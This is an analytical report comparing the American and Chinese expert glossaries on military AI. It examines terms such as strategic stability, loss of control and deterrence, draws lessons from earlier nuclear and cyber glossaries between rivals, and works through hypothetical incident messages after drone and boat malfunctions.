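The American experts define strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither actor has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. They cite no source for this definition. It covers conventional as well as nuclear force, so it is broader than the classic Cold War idea that neither side should gain by launching its nuclear weapons first.

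The American definition of strategic stability is narrower in other ways. It covers only two actors and only force used by one "against the other", so it excludes an attack on a third country or territory, although a war between the United States and China could easily start that way. The word "rational" also excludes accidents, since a software fault is not an incentive. Two countries could therefore be strategically stable in the American sense and still end up in a war that neither wanted.

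The Chinese team's March 2025 glossary probably defines strategic stability, because both sides defined nine of the terms they had exchanged in Munich. However, Tsinghua CISS's web page for the glossary gives the number of terms but not their definitions, so the comparison has to rely on other Chinese writing.

Ding and Jiang divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability is close to the American definition. They fear that AI in American forces could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike or escalate a crisis. Arms-race stability has no equivalent in the American entry. Ding and Jiang expect AI to set off a new arms race, make technology harder to control and make each side's arsenal harder for the other to assess.

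The difference affects what each side would consider a threat to stability. Suppose the United States deployed AI-guided missile defences, and China responded by building enough extra missiles to overwhelm them. Under the American definition, this would still be stable as long as neither side had a reason to attack first. Ding and Jiang would see the competition itself as evidence of instability. An earlier Tsinghua CISS paper, Zhu Rongsheng's *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), has the same emphasis. It opens with the growth of investment in military AI, including a rise in Pentagon spending from about $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in fiscal 2020.

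Chinese writers also apply the term to more actors. In the March 2026 collection, Zheng Lefeng describes the treaty system against the spread of nuclear weapons as a way to preserve "global strategic stability" (全球战略稳定), partly by keeping such weapons from terrorists. This concern does not fit the American entry, because a terrorist group cannot be one of two rivals who deter each other. A Chinese official who proposed talks on AI and strategic stability might have in mind spending, secrecy and terrorism as well as the risk of a first strike, while an American official might come prepared to discuss only the risk of a first strike.

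### A drone strikes a ship

Suppose an armed American drone is patrolling near a Chinese naval supply ship. Because of a software fault, the drone misidentifies the ship as a practice target and fires a missile that kills 12 sailors. The operator, watching by video, sends an abort command, and the drone turns away before it can fire again.

Nobody lost control by the American definition, because the operator could see the drone and stopped it, but by Li's definition the drone was out of control as soon as it stopped doing what people intended. This difference could be dangerous on a hotline. An American admiral might truthfully say "We never lost control of the drone" to reassure the Chinese side that there would be no second missile. The interpreter would probably say 无人机从未失控. A listener who understands 失控 as Li does would take this to mean that the drone did what people intended, and would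 conclude that the attack was deliberate.

If the drone were Chinese and the ship American, the risk would be reversed. A Chinese officer who said 无人机失控了 might mean only that the drone had malfunctioned. The Americans would hear "we lost control of the drone" and might shoot down every other drone in the area in case those were out of control too. In both cases it would be safer to avoid the term and say that the software misidentified the ship and the operator has stopped the drone.

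Li's legal tests would not help the admiral. The US Navy had overall control of the drone because it supplied the equipment and planned the patrol, but it lacked effective control of the strike because nobody ordered it. If the admiral explained this, China would take it as an excuse.

The strike is unintentional escalation, assuming China considers the death of 12 sailors significant. But Beijing cannot see the software and may believe for hours or days that the attack was deliberate. If it sinks an American vessel in reply, that is intentional escalation, even if Chinese leaders think they are only restoring the balance.

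The incident may also meet the second part of the American definition of an out-of-control crisis, because China cannot tell whether the strike was intentional and the United States cannot tell which of its next moves will make matters worse. In American terms, the crisis would then be out of control even though the drone never was. In Chinese, 失控 can describe either the drone or the crisis, so the officials would need to say which they meant.

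Twelve deaths are far below the threshold of 280 million for a catastrophe in China, so the incident matters at that scale only because of what might follow. When the Chinese and European experts discussed their scenario of misidentified civilian ships, they worried about gaps and biases in the training data and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to communicate after an incident.

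Strategic stability in the American sense could remain unchanged after the strike, since a software fault gives neither country a new reason to attack. That would change if Chinese commanders concluded that the next fault might hit something vital and that it was safer to destroy the drones first. If they instead fitted every supply ship with automatic guns, and the US Navy bought faster drones in response, Ding and Jiang would call the result arms-race instability, which the American glossary has no term for.

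## Earlier nuclear and cyber glossaries between rivals

At the January 2025 webinar, Xiao Qian cited an earlier nuclear glossary as one reason the AI dialogue had continued while relations between the two governments worsened. According to the Brookings transcript, Xiao recalled that five nuclear powers had published the joint glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions, and asked why China and the United States should not try the same for AI. The comparison is encouraging but not exact, because the five governments negotiated a single text, whereas the AI teams each wrote their own. Two other projects are closer to the AI dialogue because experts from rival countries wrote definitions without speaking for their governments.

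| Glossary | Authors | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, 2008 | American and Chinese scientists | English, Chinese | About 1,000 terms, most without definitions |
| Key nuclear terms, 2015 and 2022 | Five governments | English, Chinese, French, Russian | A shortlist of 200 to 300 terms for the first edition, 60 new terms in the second |
| Cyber terms, 2011 and 2014 | American and Russian experts | English, Russian | 20 terms, then 20 more |

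### Five governments, one text

The five powers are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the only countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. At their first joint conference, in London in 2009, they agreed to write a glossary, according to *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a study based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts. In 2011 they set up a working group, which China went on to lead. They said in a communiqué, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), that they did this to make their consultations more efficient.

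The five governments did most of the cutting before they negotiated any definitions, reducing more than 2,000 submitted terms to between 200 and 300 by early 2013, according to Berger and Chalmers in *The Art of the Possible* (2014). They negotiated the definitions in English and left translation until the end. In 2014 the work fell behind schedule over disputes that the governments did not make public. Berger and Chalmers expected a glossary to appear on time, though perhaps without the divisive terms. China submitted the glossary to the NPT review conference on behalf of all five governments in a note verbale dated 4 May 2015 (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2015).

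The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), followed three meetings in Beijing in 2019 and one in London in February 2020. China wanted a long document to show how much progress the five states had made, while officials from other delegations doubted that they could complete in months work they had expected to take years. China submitted the finished text on 31 December 2021, with a cover note that the United Nations published as *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2021).

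The forewords to the second edition describe its number of terms differently. The English foreword gives "60 new terms", which could mean 60 on top of those from 2015, and the French and Russian forewords match it. The Chinese foreword gives 60 entries in total (共60个词条). Both are correct if the edition contains only new entries, which is probably the case because the text has about 66 pages and an entry in four languages takes up most of a page.

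Safeguards, the inspections that check whether civilian nuclear material stays civilian, fill 14 of those pages. Strategic policy fills fewer than three and has three entries:

- To "de-target" is to keep missiles from aiming at any state's national territory in peacetime.
- Nuclear declaratory policy is policy on nuclear forces that a government announces in public statements and documents.
- A positive security assurance is a nuclear-weapon state's promise to help an NPT member without nuclear weapons if it suffers or faces nuclear aggression.

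These definitions avoid everything the five argue about. Washington and Moscow each accuse the other of making nuclear use more likely, and some observers doubt whether China's growing arsenal still fits its no-first-use policy. The entry on declaratory policy covers all such announced policies, whether or not anyone believes them. The entry on de-targeting leaves out fleets at sea and does not specify when peacetime ends, although de-targeting would matter most in a crisis. The third definition repeats, almost word for word, a promise that the UN Security Council recorded in Resolution 984 in 1995. The three entries do not include "deterrence" or "strategic stability", but the five may have defined those terms in the first edition, which this one supplements.

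Berger and Chalmers had proposed judging the project by whether the five agreed on terms that other international glossaries had not already settled, and whether the terms would be useful for future disarmament, as "nuclear warhead" or "strategic missile" would be. The first edition disappointed some countries without nuclear weapons because it borrowed definitions from bilateral glossaries, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear test ban organisation, and lacked disarmament vocabulary. The second edition is more useful for disarmament. It defines the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead as taking it apart, which includes physically separating the high explosives from the nuclear material. A treaty could use that definition to settle when a warhead no longer counts.

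One critic told Hoell and Persbo that the glossary was "adding insult to injury", because the five were at the same time questioning disarmament commitments they had made in 2000 and 2010. Officials from the five replied that the idea came from American–Soviet treaty negotiations, in which the two sides had to bring their readings of the same term closer together. They also argued that adopting existing definitions reaffirmed earlier work. This argument has some merit, because China took no part in the American–Soviet treaties and its acceptance of a definition from them is new.

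The working group gave the glossary no legal status, and no known agreement is based on it. On 3 January 2022, three days after China submitted the second edition, the leaders of the five countries repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The review conferences that received the two editions both ended without an agreed final document. The first did so because of a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the second because Russia objected to passages on a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Better definitions would not have settled either dispute. Officials from all five countries did, however, tell Hoell and Persbo of the "immense value" of a separate series of talks, in which the governments explain their nuclear doctrines and ask each other questions.

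### The scientists' glossary of 2008

By April 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control had been meeting for almost 20 years. They had often understood terms differently, even with good interpreters, and that month they took up the idea of a glossary. The Chinese drafted the first list of terms, the teams met twice in Beijing, and they settled the text in November 2007. The National Academies published the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* in April 2008. Its authors included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first American hydrogen bomb, and Hu Side of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

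For most terms, the teams only matched an English expression with a Chinese one, because nobody disagreed about the meaning. If a word with a single meaning in one language had several equivalents in the other, they wrote a common definition and printed it in both. When an expression had several meanings even within one language, the teams usually agreed on a translation and then set out the competing meanings.

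The entry for "active defense" (积极防御), for example, has three notes. In Chinese strategy, the term means striking only after the enemy has struck, preparing actively to prevent war, and counterattacking if war comes. In American usage, it means limited attacks that deny the enemy a contested area. In missile defence, it means intercepting missiles. A negotiator who has read the entry will know to ask which meaning the other side intends.

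The scientists recorded that there was no consensus on how to define "limited deterrence" (有限威慑). One note describes a force that can inflict serious damage at every stage of an escalating nuclear war, and another applies the term to France's arsenal. The teams gave Chinese equivalents but no definitions for "crisis stability" and "arms race stability", which Ding and Jiang later treated as the two parts of strategic stability.

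Even a jointly agreed text can differ between its two languages. The Chinese text defines a false-alarm rate (虚警率) as the share of alarms that no real event caused, but the English defines it as the share "triggered by real events". If a monitoring system raises 100 alarms and five are false, the rate is 5 percent by the Chinese definition and 95 percent by the English one. This is obviously a slip, but a difference in the entry on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which Zhou Enlai put forward in talks with India, looks less accidental. The English text says that many international documents have adopted the principles. The Chinese adds that they have become recognised norms guiding international relations (公认的指导国际关系的准则).

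The National Academies credit the 2008 glossary with leading to the five-power one. The timing is consistent with this, since the five powers took up the idea the following year, and Chinese experts helped write both glossaries. But the National Academies sponsored the 2008 glossary, and the officials whom Hoell and Persbo interviewed traced the idea to American–Soviet negotiations instead. There is better evidence that the 2008 glossary served as a model for the National Academies' *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms*, which the same two groups are writing and which was still in progress in June 2026. The 2008 glossary has not led to a treaty limiting American and Chinese nuclear weapons.

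### 威慑 and deterrence

The scientists translated "deterrence" as 威慑 (*wēishè*), the usual translation. They took their definition, "the prevention from action by fear of the consequences", from the Pentagon's military dictionary and translated it into Chinese. A separate entry pairs "compellence", the use of threats to make an opponent do something, with 威逼 (*wēibī*). According to a note in that entry, deterrence aims to prevent a future action and compellence to stop one already under way.

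Chinese military writers do not always distinguish deterrence from compellence. The 2001 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, gives 威慑 (deterrence) two functions: dissuading an opponent from doing something and persuading them to do something, which is compellence. The characters allow both readings because 威 means might and 慑 means to frighten, and neither indicates what the fear is supposed to achieve. The English verb "deter" includes the purpose of preventing an action.

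Suppose the United States has placed missile launchers on an ally's island, and China puts its own missile force on alert. A Chinese official describes the alert as 威慑, which the interpreter, following the glossary, translates as "deterrence". The Americans conclude that China wants to prevent further deployments, so they promise to send no more launchers. But China wants the existing launchers removed, so it keeps its force on alert. The Americans, not realizing that their offer didn't address this demand, might then suspect that China is preparing to attack.

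Pairing "deterrence" with 威慑 can mislead Chinese listeners too. If an American general says that new bombers will strengthen deterrence, someone who knows 威慑 from the textbook may think the United States intends to use the bombers to extract concessions.

It would be safer to ask what would end the threat than to rely on the choice between 威慑 and 威逼. More careful wording would not solve the problem, because 威逼 sounds like bullying and few Chinese officials would use it for their own policy. The test comes from the 2008 glossary, which says that compellence usually involves an action that stops or becomes harmless only if the opponent responds. In the example, an American diplomat could ask whether the alert would end if the United States did nothing further. If the answer was no, the diplomat would know that China wanted something removed.

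The scientists could have added a note on the wider use of 威慑, like their warning under "dissuasion" that the French *la dissuasion* means deterrence. Instead, they agreed on an American definition in both languages, so readers don't learn how Chinese officers use the word. Parallel glossaries make this mistake less likely, because a Chinese team writing its own entry has little reason to copy the Pentagon's.

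### Cybersecurity and information security

The EastWest Institute, the think tank that sponsored the first successful attempt at a US–Russian cyber glossary, said in its announcement *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* that experts from the two countries had tried for more than a decade to write one but had stalled on the word "cybersecurity". Americans treated cybersecurity as a subject of its own, while Russians considered it inseparable from information security. Both terms cover a foreign hacker shutting down a power station. But if a foreign government spreads articles that turn voters against their leaders, Russian officials see a threat to information security, while many Americans see speech that no treaty should restrict.

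Gady and Austin found in *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy* that the US and Russian governments had been unable to reach a common understanding on most aspects of cybersecurity.

On 27 April 2011, the EastWest Institute and Moscow State University's Information Security Institute published 20 agreed terms, defined in English and Russian. A dispute over content had divided the two sides from the start, and their experts kept it out of the agreed terms by treating "cyber" as a subset of "information". They could then define cyberspace as an electronic medium for information (Route Fifty, *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts*, 2011) without settling what else information security includes. Americans could accept the definitions because they concerned cyberspace, and Russians could accept them because they covered only one part of a larger subject.

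*Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* (Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues, 2014) added 20 more terms. The EastWest Institute's web page about this second report, *Critical Terminology Foundations 2*, lists the first report as having 40 terms, but the 2011 announcement and Route Fifty both give 20. The higher figure is probably the combined total, since Valery Yaschenko, who led the Russian side, had named 40 as the target when the institute hosted the experts in Brussels. He described the goal as "political" definitions that avoid technical and scientific arguments. Such definitions are easier to agree on, but governments would need the technical detail to decide whether a particular incident broke a rule.

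The sponsors hoped that the terms would lead to "rules of the road" for cyber conflict. Governments agreed on some measures in the following years, but using different terms. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced a hotline and other channels for serious incidents. Their joint statement referred to threats to or in the use of "information and communications technologies", a phrase that let them avoid choosing between "cybersecurity" and "information security".

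That December the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which both countries belong, adopted a set of confidence-building measures. In one of them, quoted in New America's *Compilation of Existing Cybersecurity and Information Security Related Definitions*, the organization asked governments to exchange lists of their national terms "in the absence of agreed terminology". Although the experts' 20 definitions had been public for two and a half years, the governments still thought they lacked a common vocabulary, and their remedy was close to a set of parallel glossaries.

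Diplomats were still working around the problem in December 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted a convention whose title describes its subject twice, first as "cybercrime" and then as certain crimes committed by means of information and communications technology systems. No government is known to have put the EastWest definitions into an official agreement.

### Where military AI differs

The 2008 nuclear glossary had a stable core of terms from physics, such as "half-life" and "fission", which still mean what they meant then. The dated entries concern policy and programmes, such as the "new triad" of American forces from a 2002 review, or a weapons computing initiative that had already changed its name before the glossary appeared. AI has far fewer settled terms. At the webinar, Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the dialogue, described an "alphabet soup" of words for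 the growth of AI before explaining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Dong Ting replied that Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as an endless accumulation of experience. On that view, it is hard to see how two governments could agree that AGI had arrived.

Slow negotiation is a bigger problem when terms change quickly. The first five-power glossary took about four years from the creation of the working group. At that pace, a negotiation that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have ended around November 2026. Separate glossaries are easier to keep current because each team can add terms without waiting for the other. The American AI experts have added terms to theirs twice since 2024. The scientists of 2008 also planned routine online updates, but added only a few terms.

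Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but physical steps separate many of them from weapons. The 2008 glossary defines "direct-use material" as nuclear material that a state can make into an explosive device without first enriching or transmuting it, and inspectors can measure enrichment. No similar measurement can distinguish an AI program that finds ships in satellite images for an insurer from one that finds them for a navy, because the two may be identical.

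Nuclear negotiators can also count the objects a treaty limits. The 2008 glossary describes how inspectors identify these objects by measuring features that every item of that type should have. It defines an alert rate as the percentage of deployed missiles that are on alert and that crews could launch within a set time. Governments can count drones and computer chips too, but those counts don't show what the software does. A figure comparable to the alert rate, such as the percentage of drones that can choose their own targets, could change overnight with a software update, and outsiders could hardly tell, as Kahl pointed out about AI-enabled platforms.

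Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue at Brookings, accepts that AI is very different from nuclear technology in many ways, but he hopes that AI norms will spread as norms against nuclear proliferation did, from two powers to others. The earlier glossaries give mixed support for this. The five-power text built on American–Soviet definitions, but the American–Russian cyber terms were not adopted in official agreements, even though their sponsors had planned multilateral talks from the start.

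Lu Chuanying draws a different lesson from cyberspace. Governments spent years on norms of responsible behaviour that were hard to verify, and ended up accusing each other of breaking them. Lu thinks technical safety is easier to agree on, since neither side wants AI to get out of control. Error rates would suit such talks because engineers can measure them without first agreeing on what "intelligence" or "control" means. One such measure, the false-alarm rate in the 2008 glossary, could be used for target-recognition software once somebody corrects its English definition.

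## Whether shared terms help without shared policy

The case for comparing vocabulary with a rival depends on four claims: rivals misread each other partly because of words, comparing definitions reveals some of these misreadings, what experts learn reaches decision-makers, and those decision-makers then make fewer dangerous mistakes. Even an excellent glossary would make nobody safer if officials never learned what was in it.

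### Misreading through words

According to the Brookings transcript of the January 2025 webinar, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, illustrated the problem by imagining one person calling an object a telephone and another calling it a wrapped instrument that can communicate. This is a weak example, because both people mean the same object and would soon realize it. The risk is greater when both sides treat two terms as equivalent although they cover different things, as with "loss of control" and 失控.

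Differences in terminology may still cause only a small part of the trouble between the two governments. In the joint publication that Sisson opens, Sun Chenghao argues that crises seldom come from machine failures alone and more often involve misread intentions or deliberate, malicious acts. The first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, also went badly for reasons a glossary would not have fixed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the Chinese delegates wanted Washington to loosen its limits on technology transfers, a request the Americans presumably understood but did not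 want to grant.

But governments have to explain their intentions in words. In May 2026, Xiao Qian warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An explanation can correct that mistake only if the other side understands it, so words probably matter most in the first hours after something goes wrong. We can only guess how much they matter, because no known crisis between the two countries began with a mistranslated AI term.

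### What a comparison reveals

Ryan Hass, who moderated the webinar, and Colin Kahl described the teams' method in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024). The teams compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published, rather than looking for "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition".

It was sensible not to reduce the American and Chinese entries to what they have in common. For meaningful human control, that would be something like "a person takes part in the attack". This would leave out the American requirement that operators be informed and the Chinese requirement of final confirmation, which are the parts worth discussing.

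Dong Ting, who joined the dialogue through its terminology working group in September 2023, gave a fuller defence at the webinar. Dong said everybody agreed that governments had to manage the risks of AI, but they disagreed on what those risks were, and some were old cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. Discussing terms, Dong said, gave the teams "conceptual meeting points" when other dialogue between the two countries was difficult. Dong sees the aim as understanding why each side defines things as it does, since the two sides sometimes share a concern but word it differently.

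Published definitions are an uneven basis for comparing terms. Jacquelyn Schneider noted that the United States had published its policies on military AI while the experts were still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. Comparing official texts therefore reveals more about American than Chinese thinking, and it reveals little about how officers on either side talk at work.

The dialogue had two other methods that did not depend on official texts. In one, each team wrote memos early on about how it thought AI systems fail. Chris Meserole considers these among the most useful things the teams exchanged. If each side believes the other does not understand the dangers and is neglecting safeguards, both have a reason to cut corners. The memos weakened that reason, and the teams could write them without first agreeing on terms.

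The other method was Schneider's scenarios, which did not specify whose system had failed. The two sides took turns proposing them, and the differences between their proposals showed what each feared most. Scenarios could also test a glossary if both teams wrote down their word for an event and then what they would do about it. If they chose the same word but different actions, they would know that they did not mean the same thing by it.

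### From the experts to the presidents

The experts have ways of reaching officials. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Joe Biden, and Xiao described a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts who contribute to the project. Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments confidence to deal with each other directly. It is much harder to show that a particular idea reached officials this way.

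The dates do not support Forrest's claim to the webinar that the Biden–Xi statement on human control over nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France promise to maintain human control over actions critical to nuclear use |
| 18 February 2024 | The experts discuss their first six glossary terms in Munich |
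| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl report that the experts share an understanding on human control of nuclear use |
| 14 May 2024 | The two governments hold their first official talks on AI |
| 30 August 2024 | The glossaries appear |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

The glossaries appeared 11 weeks before the statement, but the experts had already reached their understanding by April, so publication cannot have produced it. Forrest might reply that the earlier work on the glossaries did. However, none of the six terms that Brookings lists for the Munich meeting is specifically about nuclear weapons. The closest is human–machine interaction, which is related to human control. Each team also wrote its own glossary, so there was no common one.

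Kahl was more careful at the same event, saying only that the experts had agreed on the aim before the presidents endorsed it.

Other writers credit the official talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, treats the statement as the most significant outcome of the process that began in Geneva, as does the newsletter aisafetychina. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government already considered the restraint wise for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The American promise of 2022 supports their account of the American side. If they are right, no dialogue changed either country's policy, although one may have made a joint announcement easier.

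A briefing paper for the Lima meeting that cited the glossary could settle the question, as could a negotiator who recalled changing a phrase because of it. If the Chinese glossary's unusual phrase 有目的的人类控制 ("purposeful human control") appeared in a government document, the drafter had probably read the glossary. The Lima statement contains nothing so distinctive, and its phrase "maintain human control" was already in the 2022 promise.

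There is hardly any evidence on whether officials who know the definitions make fewer mistakes. They might make more if they see two matching headings, such as the ones for "intelligent weapons", and stop asking questions. The teams could test this by giving forty officers in each country the same incident message, half of them with notes on how the other side uses its terms. They would then ask the officers what the system in the message was doing and how they would respond. If the notes made no difference to the answers, the glossaries would need rewriting.

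### Definitions that settle policy

Some definitions contain a policy. If the two governments agreed on the five characteristics China uses to define an unacceptable autonomous weapon, they would have agreed on most of a ban. On this view, governments can't agree on common definitions until they want the same policy.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, sees a similar obstacle to arms control. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that when Lewis was asked at a Brookings event in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no." Lewis cited differences in how the two countries see the risks and a lack of data, and considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

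The objection is strong for terms that set the limits of a rule, because changing the definition changes what the rule forbids, but it is much weaker for purely descriptive terms. Two governments can agree on what it means for a crew to be unable to recall a munition and still disagree about whether munitions that can't be recalled should be legal. Parallel glossaries avoid the objection because neither team has to accept the other's entry.

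### The uses of vagueness

Governments sometimes agree only because a word is unclear. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established US–Chinese diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which usually means "recognise" or "admit". American officials held to the English wording. A glossary entry that forced both sides to choose one meaning could have prevented the agreement.

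The AI experts have relied on vague wording too. Hass and Kahl reported that both teams wanted AI-enabled weapons to operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Because the phrase includes "or", neither side has to choose between oversight and control. An American can read it as the Pentagon's standard of appropriate judgment, and a Chinese expert as controllability.

Vagueness can even help in a crisis. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. It released them after the American ambassador signed a letter stating that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Chinese media reported this as 深表歉意, a deep apology, while Washington denied that it had apologised. Both governments could accept the conflicting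 interpretations because neither had to act on the other's.

An officer who has to decide within minutes whether to sink a drone needs to know what the sender of a message meant. Vagueness is therefore dangerous for questions such as whether a machine is still moving, although it is useful for questions of blame or principle.

Leaders can still sign a vague sentence if their staff know from the glossaries how the other side will read it. But once the two meanings are public, a hostile senator or newspaper can quote them to show that the leaders did not really agree. The experts' unofficial status limits the damage, because either government can disown them.

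### Delay, influence and age

Governments can also use talks about terminology to avoid agreeing on rules. Critics suspected this of the five-power nuclear glossary, and a government that dislikes a proposed limit on weapons can stall by asking for more talks on how to define "weapon". Parallel glossaries offer less room for delay. The first edition appeared 11 months after Dong joined the working group, and nobody had to wait for it before negotiating something else.

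A plan is riskier when everything else in it depends on agreed definitions. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum with four functions: developing shared definitions and taxonomies for AI risks and incidents, routine information sharing, procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consultation and review afterwards. If officials took these in order, a dispute over the taxonomy could delay the first incident notification.

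Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news, before negotiating detailed rules on disclosure. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each side to share its methods without bargaining over them. Sharing before negotiating seems better, because engineers who discuss a real accident will soon find out which words they use differently and can use the accident as an example to explain what they mean.

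Since the webinar, Dong (2025) has argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining a risk is a form of power, because whoever defines the problem also shapes the solution. In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Dong adds that European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI builds on Europe's experience as a regulator, and that China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by aisafetychina, says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

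Dong concludes that a single framework for governing AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary. That fits the webinar's argument for comparing definitions, since parallel glossaries show which side wrote each definition. But the selection of terms can still favour one side's concerns, even if each team writes its own entries. A list that included "existential risk" but not "technology blockade" would do this.

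Unofficial definitions also bind nobody and go out of date. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" (建设性战略稳定关系) based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to the Chinese news site Caixin. The American entry on strategic stability covers only incentives to use force, but the presidents' phrase describes the whole relationship, so an official who relied on the entry would misread the agreement. The experts cannot make the presidents follow their definition, but they can fix the entry with a dated note on the new usage. Because their work is unofficial, they need nobody's approval to add it.

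### A message that a system was out of control

Some terms would be useful even to governments that agreed on nothing else, because a duty officer needs them to explain what has just happened. Navies already share terms of this kind. In 2014, the American and Chinese navies and others in the western Pacific adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, which includes a list of standard signals. Captains can use these to signal a turn even if they disagree about who owns the surrounding water.

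Suppose an uncrewed American boat leaves its patrol area and heads towards a Chinese naval base. Washington sends a message that the system "was out of control". A Chinese officer could understand this in at least four ways:

- The boat had a fault, and the crew has since fixed it.
- The boat is still moving, and nobody can steer it.
- Someone else has hacked the boat and is steering it.
- The boat's operator has disobeyed orders.

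The officer might ignore the boat in the first case and sink it in the second. In the third, the two governments might look for the hacker together. In the fourth, the officer would want to know whether the same operator has other boats.

Translation makes the first two readings harder to tell apart. The English "was" suggests that the problem is over. Chinese verbs have no tense, and the obvious translation, 系统失控了, ends with the particle 了, which here most naturally signals a new situation that still holds. The officer would probably conclude that the boat was still loose. To keep the English meaning, the interpreter would need something like 一度失控, "was out of control for a time". In the other direction, if a Chinese officer reports 系统失控了 and the interpreter says "the system was out of control", the Americans may relax too early.

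A safer message would read: "At 02:10 UTC our uncrewed boat left its patrol area because of a navigation fault. Nobody ordered this. We cannot steer or stop it. It carries no weapons or explosives and will run out of fuel at about 05:00. You may disable it."

The words in this message that need agreed translations are ordinary ones. "Disable" might mean fouling the propeller with a net or firing a missile, and "stop" could mean either 中止 (suspend) or 终止 (end). The message does not contain "control", "autonomous" or "AI", the terms on which the experts have spent much of their effort. The Chinese officer can respond without knowing whether the boat uses AI.

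At 02:20 the sender may not yet know the cause. A form that requires one would encourage officers to guess, and a wrong guess would make the next message less credible. The form should therefore allow "cause unknown".

Governments can also lie in clear language. If the boat were on a spying mission, Washington could still blame a navigation fault. But a specific lie is easier to catch than a vague one. A claim that the boat ran out of fuel at 05:00 can be disproved if it is still travelling at 07:00, while a claim that it was "out of control" leaves nothing to check. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell real failures from hostile acts. Kahl also proposes agreed ways to verify texts and voices, in case someone uses AI to imitate an official.

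Shared terms don't help if one side doesn't answer the other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. China-US Focus called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because earlier crisis channels had worked poorly. A written message is somewhat more reliable than a call, because an official can read it without first getting permission to talk.

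### Categories for an incident report

Two of Kahl's proposals in the joint publication directly concern vocabulary: a shared taxonomy of failures and incidents, "categorized by risk, volume, and time", and mutual definitions of dangerous military actions that involve AI. Kahl takes the categories from Sisson's account of how an AI-powered crisis begins.

Sisson divides technical causes into model errors that engineers can identify, model errors that they cannot, and unintentional signal distortion, for example by space weather. Governments' uses of AI fall into four categories, depending on whether the act was intentional and whether it disrupted or destroyed something. Disruption includes corrupting, distorting, denying or flooding a function. Destruction can be physical or by cyberattack.

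The table gives a clear case and a harder one for each of the four categories of use.

| Category | Clear case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional disruption | A crew jams a drone's radio link on orders | Software jams the link by itself under standing orders |
| Intentional destruction | A ship shoots down a drone | A cyberattack erases software that engineers can reload in a week |
| Accidental or unauthorised disruption | A cyber tool floods the wrong network | An officer jams a satellite against orders |
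| Accidental or unauthorised destruction | A missile hits the wrong ship | A munition destroys a radar of an approved type that its commander did not know was there |

The erased software shows that "destruction" needs a test, such as whether and how soon the owner can restore the function. The munition is a harder case because its commander intended it to destroy radars of that type, but not that particular one. The United States might call the strike an accident, while China might call it intentional because the weapon did what its commander had approved. A shared definition would have to specify whether intending to destroy a class of targets counts as intending to destroy each target in it.

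Kahl's list also groups accidental and unauthorised acts together, but an incident form should separate them because they call for different responses. After an accident, the other side wants to know whether similar machines have the same fault, whereas after an unauthorised act it wants to know whether the government still commands its own forces.

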